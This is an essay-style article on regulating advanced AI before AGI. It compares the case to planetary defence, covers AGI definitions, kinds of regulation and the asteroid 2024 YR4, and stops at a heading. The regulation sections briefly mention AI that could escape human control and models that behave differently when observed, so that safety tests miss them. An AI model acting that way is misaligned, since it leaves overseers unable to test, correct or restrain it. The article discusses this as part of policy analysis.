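# The Case for Regulating Advanced AI Before Artificial General Intelligence Arrives, and the Planetary-Defence Analogy

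## What it means to regulate advanced AI before AGI arrives

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive work about as well as capable humans. Some researchers and campaigners think governments should have binding rules for the most capable AI systems in force before AGI exists. They argue that it takes years to write laws, train inspectors and develop test methods, and that a system as able as its makers might spread or escape control faster than a legislature could respond. A government that waited for proof would therefore act too late. Opponents usually reply that it is too soon to regulate, because nobody yet knows what such systems will look like or which dangers will be real. A rule passed now may guard against the wrong thing and stay in force long after the mistake is obvious.

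### AGI and the terms around it

Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best humans at almost every cognitive task. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) recounts that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book made the word common, counted scientific creativity, social skills and general wisdom among those tasks. Transformative AI is AI whose effect on society is at least as large as that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because the term is defined by effects, a system could be transformative without resembling a human mind, and an AGI that never left the laboratory would not qualify. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, as GPT-4 was in 2023 but no longer is.

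Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that many people who say "AGI" today mean superintelligence. He treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. For example, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

Even people who mean only AGI define it by different measures. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes systems "generally smarter than humans", a phrase that includes no criterion of autonomy or economic value.

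*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches the range and depth of cognitive skill of a single well-educated adult. It starts from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of ability tests, splits cognition into ten areas worth 10% each, and adapts the human tests for AI systems. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 had full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the capacity to keep learning from recent experience. These scores are more than a year old and are no guide to current models, but the standard itself has not dated. It deliberately leaves out economic value, so a system that automated most office work but could not remember what it did last week might meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter but not this one.

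By some definitions AGI has already arrived. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that it had, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and that its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to judge. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, then said that "AGI has arrived". Other veterans of the field disagree. Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not have to take in the whole internet to learn, and Ben Goertzel, who had been using Astra, found it faster than himself but without a creative spark.

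AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition or a threshold, and that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted. Scores can also depend heavily on the testing software. In the paper's comparison of results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which an AI must work out the rules of unfamiliar environments, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that kept the model's reasoning from one step to the next. The benchmark's makers had warned that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

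More data may not do much to settle disputes about AGI, because people define the term differently. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) recalls the 2023 dispute over a research team's report of "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. The two sides largely agreed about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it fit that description. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) found that much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive also comes from differing definitions.

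People therefore do not agree on when "before AGI" ends. How much this matters depends on how someone uses the phrase. It can be vague and still work as a rough deadline, just as "before winter" is a sensible time to mend a roof although nobody can name the day winter starts. Anyone who accepts Brockman's view will say the deadline has passed, but the worry behind it is about systems that people can no longer correct or restrain, and an announcement that AGI has arrived does not remove that worry.

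The term "AGI" fails as a legal trigger. Schuett (2023), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, draws on European and American law to argue that a legal definition should cover neither too much nor too little, and should be precise, understandable, practicable and able to survive technical change. Schuett found that even "artificial intelligence" doesn't meet these requirements, partly because so many definitions compare machines with human intelligence, which is itself in dispute. Nearly all definitions of AGI make the same comparison. Schuett recommends that legislators name the risky techniques, applications or capabilities instead. OpenAI and Microsoft once used AGI as a trigger in a contract between the two companies. In September 2026, Brockman said the term no longer had that role and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras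 Tour*).

### Five kinds of rule, and the capacity to use them

The word "regulation" is nearly as loose. Chesterman (2026) observes in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that technology companies increasingly accept the need for regulation in theory while opposing any specific proposal. Agreement on the word alone therefore means little. Schuett offers a useful starting definition of regulation as binding legal rules that aim to change people's behaviour for some public purpose. This definition excludes promises that a company can drop at will, but it still covers at least five different things.

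Disclosure rules require a developer to tell the public or a regulator facts such as how it tests its models and what has gone wrong with them. They do not restrict what the developer builds or sells.

Testing and audit rules go further because they require someone to examine the model itself, but they work only as well as the tests do. A legal requirement to check for a dangerous ability achieves little if nobody knows how to detect that ability or if the model behaves differently when observed.

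Under licensing, a developer needs an authority's approval before releasing a model or, in stricter versions, before training one. Medicines are the familiar precedent. After thalidomide had left more than 10,000 babies with severe physical abnormalities, the United States passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which required rigorous clinical trials of new drugs (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025, *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*).

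Under liability law, a court makes the developer pay for harm after it occurs, and the prospect of paying is supposed to make developers careful beforehand. Legislators don't need to foresee the particular accident. But the deterrent weakens once the possible harm exceeds what any company could pay, and it fails entirely if no working court would be left to hear the claim.

Prohibition forbids a kind of system or use outright. Chesterman thinks the main gap in global AI governance is the lack of such red lines, above all against AI that nobody could control or contain. Bans are hard to write because they have to describe what is forbidden well enough for an engineer to know when a system is close to crossing the line.

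A person can favour one of these and oppose another without contradiction. The objection that it is too soon is a serious one to licensing every large model based on a list of dangers that may prove wrong, but it is much weaker against a duty to report accidents.

All five differ from building a government's capacity to act, which means hiring people who understand the models, buying the computers to run them, and arranging access to them. Capacity alone doesn't oblige companies to do anything. Several countries set up AI safety institutes after a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, and by 2025 Britain and the United States had renamed theirs, in what Chesterman describes as a wider retreat from the theme of safety. The American review of new models before release is also largely a form of capacity, because officials may learn a great deal from a voluntary review but cannot insist on one. Constantin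 (2026) reported in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that when Astra came out, the review was voluntary and expressly gave officials no power to require approval before release. The article also reported that the European Commission had legal powers to evaluate a model, but only once it was on the market.

### The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

The standard formulation of the debate over timing is the Collingridge dilemma, from David Collingridge's book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, he writes in a passage quoted by Eguiluz and colleagues, "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is plain, change has become "expensive, difficult and time consuming", because factories, habits, investments and jobs have grown up around the technology.

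Chesterman gives an example of each problem. The United States passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1984. Read literally, it threatened people with jail for sharing a password with a spouse or visiting the wrong website from an office computer. By contrast, governments did little about social media for two decades and are now struggling with harms from services that billions of people use.

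Each side in the AI debate relies on one half of Collingridge's dilemma. Those who want rules before AGI argue that a technology becomes harder to control over time, while those who say it is too soon argue that nobody yet knows what needs controlling. Collingridge held that both claims are true, so citing the dilemma cannot settle the debate. It is more useful to ask how quickly AI is becoming harder to control, how quickly knowledge about it is growing, and how hard it would be to undo a mistaken rule. As Eguiluz and colleagues note, Collingridge did not think the dilemma was hopeless. He favoured forms of control that could adapt to new evidence.

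The case for acting before AGI also requires a stronger claim than Collingridge's, which was that late change is difficult but still possible. Commercial aviation is an example of late change working. Someone who boarded an airliner in the United States or Canada in 1959 ran a risk of about 1 in 25,000 that the flight would end in a fatal crash; the odds in the United States and the European Union are now about 1 in 29 million. Eguiluz and colleagues credit increasingly strict safety rules and present this as an argument for regulation. It supports *early* regulation less clearly, since many of those rules came decades into the history of commercial flight. Regulators could learn from crashes because society was still able to investigate after each one. Anyone who argues that waiting for AGI would make regulation too late, and not just more difficult, has to show that AI might not leave that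 chance.

The pacing problem, which writers often conflate with Collingridge's dilemma, is the tendency of technology to change faster than law. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, describe it as a structural failing of legal institutions and say that it compounds the dilemma. Even a legislature that knew exactly what to do would need time to draft, negotiate and enforce a law, and the models would keep changing in the meantime. The European Commission, for example, proposed its AI Act in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released.

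Both camps can also cite the slowness of lawmaking. It is a reason to start early, but it also means that a detailed rule will probably be out of date by the time it takes effect. Carvão and colleagues warn that prescriptive mandates risk freezing early assumptions into law. Together, these points favour starting early with rules that are easy to revise, though getting a parliament to pass such rules is harder than recommending them.

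### How the dispute began

The modern argument took shape in the mid-2010s, after Bostrom's book drew wide attention to the risks of superintelligence. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, compared worrying about such risks to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison implied that the problem was very far off and might never arise.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell answered both claims in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019). Russell argued that when to start preparing depends on how long a solution takes as well as how far off the danger is, as it would with an asteroid on course for Earth. On the second claim, he replied that companies and governments were already pouring money and talent into ever more capable AI, whereas nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars. He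 suggested that a closer comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe, drink or eat on arrival.

Russell has the better argument, but he and Ng were debating research, not law. Ng was explaining what scientists should worry about, and Russell's article called on the field to change how it designs AI systems. An argument for starting research now isn't enough to justify binding rules now, because misdirected research can simply stop, while a misdirected law has to be repealed. In 2026, with the head of Nvidia and the president of OpenAI both saying that AGI is here, few people can still argue for waiting on the grounds that AGI is far off. Opponents of regulation now rely more on the other objection, that nobody knows which rules to write.

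### Laws in force in December 2026

The main laws already in force that apply to developers of frontier models are the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53, South Korea's AI Basic Act and China's interim measures on generative AI services. New York has enacted the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The United States has no comparable federal statute.

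## How planetary defence works and how much warning it needs

Governments already prepare for the threat in Russell's comparison, an asteroid on course for Earth. Planetary defence means finding asteroids and comets that could hit Earth, and preparing to deflect them or limit the damage. Telescopes search the sky, and computing centres calculate each object's orbit and its chance of hitting Earth. If that chance is high enough to cause concern, astronomers measure the object more closely, and governments decide whether to deflect it with a spacecraft or evacuate the area it could hit. The warning needed depends on how long these steps take and how hard a spacecraft can push.

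### Searching the sky

In 1998 NASA, under pressure from Congress, set out to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least one kilometre across within ten years. Asteroids of that size could do damage worldwide, but there are only about a thousand of them, and NASA reached the target around 2011. In 2005 Congress set a much harder target in law, requiring NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by the end of 2020, but did not fund the work. NASA replied in 2007 that it could not start a new programme within its budget, and for several years it kept spending only about $4 million a year on the search. When the deadline passed, astronomers had found roughly 40% of an estimated 25,000 such objects.

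The best instrument for completing the asteroid catalogue is an infrared telescope in space, which can detect the heat of dark asteroids and look closer to the Sun than ground telescopes can. Scientists first proposed one to NASA in 2006, but NASA committed to the mission, now named NEO Surveyor, only in 2019. NASA (2026) reported in October that the sunshade was ready and the spacecraft was still being developed. Colonel Todd Borzych's review for NASA, *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2025), gave September 2027 as the earliest launch date. The telescope will need about a decade to bring the catalogue to 90%, so NASA will probably meet the 2005 mandate more than fifteen years late.

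NASA set up the office behind the search, the Planetary Defense Coordination Office, only in January 2016, after its inspector general had criticised the earlier programme as loosely structured and short of staff.

Astronomers have now catalogued more than 40,000 near-Earth asteroids. They have found nearly all of those wider than a kilometre, a little under half of those wider than 140 metres, and only a small share of those around 50 metres wide, which could devastate a city. Smaller ones still arrive without warning. In 2013 an object about 20 metres across exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia. Borzych reports that it damaged more than 7,200 buildings and injured more than 1,500 people.

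### Working out the odds and the size

Three systems check the whole catalogue for possible impacts over the next hundred years: Sentry at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, Aegis at the European Space Agency (ESA) and NEODyS in Italy. Measurements never determine an orbit exactly, so each system estimates what share of the orbits that fit the measurements would lead to a collision. Astronomers then rate the danger from 0 to 10 on the Torino scale, which combines the probability of an impact with its energy.

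Size is harder to establish than most people would expect. A telescope records how bright an asteroid looks, and a small pale one can look just like a large dark one. Farnocchia, Fenucci and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact Hazard Assessment for Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, give the standard conversion:

$$D = 1329\text{ km}\times\frac{10^{-H/5}}{\sqrt{p}}$$

Here *D* is the diameter, *H* is the brightness on astronomers' standard scale and *p* is the fraction of sunlight the surface reflects. For the asteroid 2024 YR4, *H* was about 24, so if *p* was between 5% and 25%, the diameter was between about 90 and 40 metres. Mass grows with the cube of the diameter, so the asteroid would be about eleven times as heavy at the larger size as at the smaller, and that much harder to move.

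### Moving an asteroid

Engineers have tested one method of deflecting asteroids in space, which is to fly a spacecraft into them. NASA's Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) hit Dimorphos, a harmless asteroid 151 metres across, at around 23,000 kilometres an hour on 26 September 2022. As BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *A crater as big as a stadium has been spotted* (2026) explains, NASA chose Dimorphos partly because it circles a larger asteroid, Didymos. A slight change in speed is very hard to detect in a vast orbit around the Sun, but it soon shows in an orbit that takes half a day.

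Before the collision, Dimorphos took about 11 hours and 55 minutes to circle Didymos, according to Greenwood's *First Images Reveal Results of NASA’s Asteroid-Smashing Mission*. DART hit Dimorphos head-on and slowed it, so it dropped into a tighter orbit and now completes each circuit 33 minutes sooner. For a small push along a circular orbit, the percentage change in the period is three times the percentage change in speed. DART cut the period by 4.6%, so it changed the speed by about 1.5%. Dimorphos had been moving at about 17 centimetres a second, so the change was roughly 2.7 millimetres a second, the same figure that the mission's scientists published.

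Much of that push came from rock that the impact threw backwards, as exhaust pushes a rocket. The strength of that push depends on what the asteroid is made of, and ESA's Hera spacecraft is now at Dimorphos to find out. Hera left Earth in October 2024 and reached the pair in November 2026. It began its survey from 25 to 30 kilometres away, according to ESA's *Hera spacecraft in ‘rectangular orbit’ around target asteroids*. Scientists had argued over whether DART had left a crater, reshaped the whole asteroid or barely altered it. The first images show a crater across the asteroid's entire width and one flattened face, with the rest of the surface much as it was. Dimorphos is also tumbling, with a swarm of boulders around it. Hera still has to measure the asteroid's mass, which researchers need to work out how efficient the impact was. Even then, they will have results from only one asteroid,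 and the next may respond differently.

### How the required push depends on time

The Earth travels its own diameter in about seven minutes, so a deflection can succeed by making the asteroid arrive slightly early or late. A push along the asteroid's direction of travel changes the length of its orbit around the Sun, and the difference builds up with every circuit. After a time *t*, a change in speed Δ*v* has moved the asteroid along its path by about 3Δ*vt*. The three is the same factor that turned DART's change in period into a change in speed. If the asteroid has to shift by one Earth radius, or 6,378 kilometres, then

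$$\Delta v \approx \frac{6{,}378\text{ km}}{3t} \approx \frac{0.07\text{ m/s}}{t\text{ in years}}$$

| Years between push and impact | Change in speed needed | Compared with DART's effect on Dimorphos |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 cm/s | 26 times |
| 5 | 1.4 cm/s | 5 times |
| 10 | 0.7 cm/s | 2.6 times |
| 26 | 0.27 cm/s | about the same |

The formula gives only a rough estimate. It assumes a nearly circular orbit, a push exactly along the direction of travel and enough time for at least one full orbit. With less time, the difference cannot build up, and the asteroid may need up to three times the push, or about 20 cm/s one year before impact. On an elongated orbit, a push works better near the Sun, where the asteroid moves fastest. The formula also ignores the Earth's gravity, which pulls in objects that would otherwise just miss. An asteroid striking at 17.3 kilometres a second, the speed Farnocchia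 and colleagues calculated for 2024 YR4, would have to clear about 1.3 Earth radii.

The size of the asteroid matters even more. DART would have changed the speed of a 60-metre asteroid of the same density by about 4 cm/s, because such an object has only a sixteenth of the mass of Dimorphos. The impact might also have broken it up, since loose pieces can escape from such a small body at about that speed. A 300-metre asteroid has eight times the mass of Dimorphos, and the same impact would have to happen two centuries before the predicted collision to make it miss Earth. A space agency would need many impactors, much heavier ones or a nuclear explosion to deflect an asteroid that large.

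The *t* in the formula starts when the spacecraft reaches the asteroid, so the time spent building and flying it must be subtracted from the warning time. NASA began the preliminary design of DART in 2017, launched it in November 2021 and reached Dimorphos ten months later, a little over five years in all. At that pace, ten years of warning would leave less than five for the push to take effect, and the change in speed needed would rise from 0.7 to about 1.5 cm/s. A scouting mission to measure the asteroid beforehand would take more time. *Preliminary Analysis into the Feasibility of Missions to Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2025) notes that American planetary scientists ranked a rapid flyby of a 50-to-100-metre asteroid first among planetary-defence demonstrations in their 2022 review of priorities.

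When there is no time to deflect an asteroid, the remaining option is evacuation. *When It Strikes, Are We Ready?* describes a 2021 exercise in which experts had about six months to deal with a fictional asteroid, while ten disaster managers criticised the response. By the formula, a deflection six months before impact requires a velocity change of at least 14 cm/s, even with a spacecraft already beside the target, and no agency could have built and flown one in time. Unlike people who prepare for earthquakes, evacuation planners know the date in advance. Nearly eight years ahead, Farnocchia and colleagues could say that if 2024 YR4 hit, it would do so between 13:52 and 14:16 Universal Time on 22 December 2032, though not yet where along a track from the eastern Pacific across South America and Africa.

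### The case of 2024 YR4

A NASA-funded telescope in Chile first detected the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. It had approached from the daytime sky and passed Earth two days earlier. The three monitoring systems soon calculated a chance of about 0.05% that it would hit Earth in 2032.

On 8 January the teams' figures differed by a factor of five, chiefly because they weighted observations differently. As the odds of impact neared 1%, the teams started meeting, at first daily, to go through one another's assumptions and ask observers about doubtful measurements. They did not try to force agreement, but their results came much closer together. All three systems' estimates passed 1% on 27 January and peaked on 18 February, at 3.1%, 2.8% and 2.3%. No asteroid had ranked as high on the Torino scale in twenty years. On 19 February, observations from the Very Large Telescope in Chile halved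 the odds, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk*. By 24 February they had fallen to 0.004%.

The rise did not mean that the asteroid was drifting towards Earth. In January the measurements still allowed a band of possible positions hundreds of thousands of kilometres long, with the Earth inside it. New data shortened the band, and while the Earth stayed near the middle, it took up a growing share of what was left. The odds collapsed once the band began to shrink away from the Earth. Farnocchia and colleagues approximate the probability as

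$$P \approx \frac{c}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-\mu^2/2\sigma^2}$$

where *c* is the width of the target, *μ* is the best estimate of how far the asteroid will miss by and *σ* is the uncertainty in that estimate. At the peak, *μ* was 120,000 kilometres and *σ* was 153,000. A day later they were 200,000 and 126,000. With *c* at about 16,700 kilometres, which is the Earth's diameter enlarged to allow for gravity, the formula gives 3.2% and then 1.5%. Sentry, using its full calculation, reported 3.1% and 1.5%.

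When the odds of impact peaked, the teams could not know that the next observations would lower them. They drew ten orbits at random from those still possible and simulated what telescopes would see over the following months. In seven cases the odds soon fell well below 1%. In an eighth they did so only after simulated James Webb Space Telescope observations in May, and in the other two they rose above 10%.

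Either of those outcomes would have put governments in a difficult position. By spring 2025 the asteroid was too faint for any telescope on the ground, and would remain so until 2028. According to *2024 YR4* (2026), a search for the asteroid in older survey images, 2028 would be too late to prepare a mission to redirect it. Old images had ended the previous big scare, in 2004, when the much larger asteroid Apophis briefly had a 2.7% chance of hitting Earth in 2029, but they didn't help this time. Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues (2026), in *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*, found only one archived frame, from 2016, that still covered the right patch of sky, and the asteroid's image may have fallen into the gap between two of the camera's chips. Without Webb, governments might have had to start paying for a spacecraft while a miss was still much more likely than an impact.

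After astronomers ruled out an impact with Earth, asteroid 2024 YR4 still had a 4% chance of hitting the Moon in 2032. The Webb telescope detected it again in February 2026, when it was fainter than any near-Earth object previously detected. From those images, de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues calculated that it will pass about 22,900 kilometres from the Moon's centre and ruled out any collision with Earth for the next century (*JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, 2026). Farnocchia estimates its diameter at about 61 metres (*Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4*, 2026).

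### Agreed thresholds and who decides

On 29 January 2025 the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), which links observatories and institutes around the world, issued its first formal notice of a possible impact. IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) gave the odds as 1.3%, along with the date and the places at risk. IAWN had already decided to issue a notice for any object wider than about 10 metres with more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth. Published accounts differ on how many years away the possible impact can be. Farnocchia and colleagues say up to 50, and Koschny, Fast and Kofler (2024), in *About the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN)*, say up to 20, but 2024 YR4 met both criteria.

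Because the threshold already existed, nobody had to decide during an alarm whether 1% was enough to tell the world. The notices went out despite bad timing. Borzych records that a new American administration, unfamiliar with the notification rules, had taken office nine days earlier, and that wildfires had destroyed the homes of 150 people who worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and forced a server there to shut down.

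Nearly every notice triggered by a 1% chance of impact will be a false alarm. Governments can accept this because a notice requires little more than sharing information and continuing to observe. The agreed conditions for more expensive steps are stricter. Space agencies start planning possible missions only if the object is also wider than about 50 metres, and the guidelines recommend preparations on the ground only once the chance of an impact within 20 years passes 10%.

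The teams also published the odds as they changed, once they agreed that their results were consistent. This led to several weeks of headlines about a growing danger from an asteroid that would probably miss. But the specialists knew that odds usually rise before they fall, and could say so while the odds were still rising. The observations were public too, so outside astronomers could check that the odds had fallen because of new data and not a wish to calm people.

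The arrangements for acting on a warning are much weaker. IAWN sends its notices to the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, where delegations from spacefaring nations work out what missions are possible, and to the United Nations Office for Outer Space Affairs, which passes them on to all member states. None of these bodies can order a launch. That decision belongs to the states that own the rockets, and the odds of 2024 YR4 hitting Earth fell before any of them had to make it. *Responsibility to defend Earth as a core principle* argues that the present arrangements could not stop a powerful state from acting alone. Other countries would have reason to object, because a deflection that fell short could move the impact from one country to another, and a spacecraft able to steer an asteroid away from Earth could in principle steer one towards it.

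## The asteroid analogy: what it shows and where it breaks down

Russell supposes that astronomers find a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, and asks whether anyone would wait until 2068 "to start working on a solution". He expects that a worldwide emergency project would begin at once, because nobody could say in advance how long a solution would take.

*Human Compatible*, the 2019 book from which Russell adapted that passage, makes a similar point with aliens. As Henshall retells it in a 2023 *TIME* profile, a superior civilisation emails humanity to say it will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and gets the automatic reply "Humanity is currently out of office." The aliens are a closer match for AI than the asteroid is, because their arrival date is vague and they can think. Russell told Henshall that humanity "returned to the office" in March 2023, when an open letter he had signed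 called for a pause on giant AI experiments.

The physicist Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute published that letter, wrote the other well-known version a month later. Tegmark (2023), in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, imagines an asteroid that half of all astronomers think has at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction, but he gives no date for the impact. He chose the figure because, by his account, a recent survey had found that half of AI researchers thought the same about AI. The title refers to a 2021 satirical film in which scientists have a workable plan to deflect an incoming object, but the plan fails because of lobbyists, politicians and celebrity gossip. Most of the essay translates common claims about AI into claims about the asteroid. "There is no asteroid" stands for the belief that AGI is impossible, and "Don't deflect the asteroid,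 because it's valuable" for the belief that superintelligence is too useful to prevent.

Writers still use the comparison. In *Existential AI risk* (2025), the economist Judith Chevalier looks at what governments spend on asteroids for clues to what they might spend on AI safety. In 2026 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants a worldwide ban on advanced AI, published a parable called the "Asteroid of Immortality" to mock the idea that the medical benefits of superintelligence justify the danger.

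### From preparing to regulating

Written out as premises, the argument is short:

1. Advanced AI could do vast harm, perhaps harm that nobody could reverse.
2. Nobody knows how long it will take to prepare, and it could take a long time.
3. Preparations that are unfinished when the danger arrives may be worth little.

So people should start work long before they expect the danger to arrive.

Like Russell's reply to Ng, this conclusion supports preparatory work but does not establish a need for regulation. A government could accept every premise and respond only by paying for research, as it pays for telescopes. The case for regulation requires a further premise, usually that private developers will not prepare enough unless someone makes them.

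Tegmark writes that the industry has proved "incapable" of regulating itself. He cites four old pieces of advice about powerful AI, which were not to teach it to code, connect it to the internet, give outside programmers access to it or start an arms race. By 2023 companies had ignored all four. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company could ignore the advice and still prepare seriously in other ways. Tegmark's explanation is more persuasive. He thinks the heads of these companies mean well, but each is in a race and none can pause alone. If he is right, even conscientious developers will prepare too little.

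More recent evidence concerns whether voluntary preparations last. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had dismantled its Preparedness team, which judged whether a model had become dangerous. Shortly before, the company had said it could no longer rule out that one of its models had "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest rating on its own scale. Bilge writes for ControlAI, a campaign group, and the team's work may not have stopped. Still, OpenAI had set up the team voluntarily and was free to close it.

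Developers have selfish reasons to be careful. Russell points out that the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima severely slowed the growth of the nuclear industry. Between 1991 and 2010, the industry added about a tenth as much net capacity each year as it had just before Chernobyl. An AI company that caused a comparable disaster could ruin its own market. But the company would keep everything it had saved by skimping on safety, while its competitors would share the loss of the market and most of the victims would be neither its customers nor its shareholders. Developers will therefore probably prepare somewhat, but less than the public would want.

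Even that does not quite show that regulation is needed, because governments could make up the shortfall with public money. Law becomes necessary where only the developer can do the work. An outside laboratory, however well funded, can study AI safety in general, but it cannot inspect an unreleased model without permission, delay its release or secure the developer's systems against theft. An opinion piece in TIME concluded that technology companies "cannot be trusted to self-regulate" after a claim that employees could have stolen OpenAI's most advanced systems, including GPT-4.

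*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) instead argues that states have an international obligation to regulate AI. That would make developers' motives less important, but the argument then depends on a contestable claim about what international law requires instead of a claim about how companies behave.

### Measured odds and expert guesses

The answer to Russell's question seems obvious because he has already said that the asteroid will hit. Nobody has shown that AI will cause a comparable catastrophe. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) say that a forecaster can justify a probability by pointing to similar past events, reasoning from a reliable model or asking others to trust the forecaster's judgement. For asteroids, scientists can combine past events with a model. They use records of thousands of small impacts to estimate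 how often large ones happen, and they can calculate roughly how much energy would cause a global catastrophe. Human extinction caused by AI has no past cases and no accepted model, so forecasters have to rely on judgement.

Those judgements differ enormously. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and specialist forecasters tried to persuade one another. They gave these chances of AI causing human extinction by 2100:

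| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Specialist forecasters | close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

Few participants changed their minds, although the organisers offered money for persuading others. The teams tracking asteroid 2024 YR4 also disagreed at first, but they had the same observations and laws of motion, and their figures were close within weeks. Even one person's estimate of AI risk can vary with the occasion. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton saying he would give governments a figure of 10% over twenty years, and saying on another occasion that he actually thought the risk was above 50%.

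We also cannot use forecasters' track records to decide whom to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability of an event and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet under one standard scoring rule, it would take around 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the first was better.

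More evidence may not settle the matter either. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* (2026) points out that every new measurement of an asteroid's position moves all competent astronomers towards the same answer, whereas two people can read the same news about AI in opposite ways. If a new model finds many unknown security flaws, one person may conclude that AI is advancing beyond human control, and another that the scare will finally prompt regulators to act. The essay goes too far when it suggests that a thousand years of safe AI would leave the disagreement intact. This assumes that optimists and pessimists predict the same events right up to the catastrophe, but they could well make different predictions about, say, whether safety methods that work on today's models will keep working on stronger ones.

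Defenders of the analogy can reply that preparation can be justified without exact odds. Chevalier puts the chance of an asteroid strike that might collapse civilisation at about 1 in 700,000 a year, or roughly 0.011% between 2022 and 2100. Governments pay for defence against asteroids, and the median specialist forecaster, from the more sceptical group, thought extinction from AI was about 35 times as likely as such a strike.

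This is a good reply to anyone who wants to do nothing, but the estimates of AI risk that it compares with measured asteroid risks are still guesses. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that these guesses are too high, partly because AI research attracts people who think AI could transform the world. They also hold that a government should not restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. That principle is a weak argument against funding research, but a much stronger one against forbidding a company to release a model.

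AI policy is also limited in what it can copy from planetary defence because nobody has measured the odds of an AI catastrophe. Astronomers can agree to warn the world when the chance of an impact passes 1%, since everyone can see when it does. A law that took effect when the risk from AI passed 1% would be unworkable, because some experts would say the risk passed that level years ago and others that it never will.

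### An asteroid brings no benefits

An asteroid strike would benefit nobody, so the only downside of preventing one is the price of the mission. Preventing or delaying superintelligence could also mean giving up large benefits. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure the diseases that kill most of them and perhaps reverse ageing.

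In his simplest model, people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, they would have about 1,400, because their risk of death each year would stay at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that launching it kills everyone, then a launch raises average life expectancy as long as

$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40$$

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. With a more modest gain of 20 years, from 40 to 60, the limit falls to about 33%.

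Yudkowsky was mocking this argument with his parable, and the statistician Olle Häggström called the position abhorrent. The model adds up the expected years of life of only the people alive today, so it leaves out all later generations. It would also justify a launch that was certain to kill 97% of the population if the survivors each lived another 1,400 years. And a company that launches superintelligence would put everyone at risk without the consent that a heart patient gives before an operation.

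These are reasons to doubt the 97%, but they do not restore the asteroid analogy. If AI could save many lives, people could die because of a delay, which Russell's example leaves out. Russell replies that there will be no benefits unless someone deals with the risks, and asks whether nuclear safety engineers are "against electricity". This is a persuasive defence of safety work, but it leaves open how long people should wait for the benefits while that work goes on.

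For many of the parameter values Bostrom tries, the best course is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before using it fully, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. The benefits of AI therefore count heavily against a long ban, but much less against having safety tests ready when the pause begins.

### People build AI

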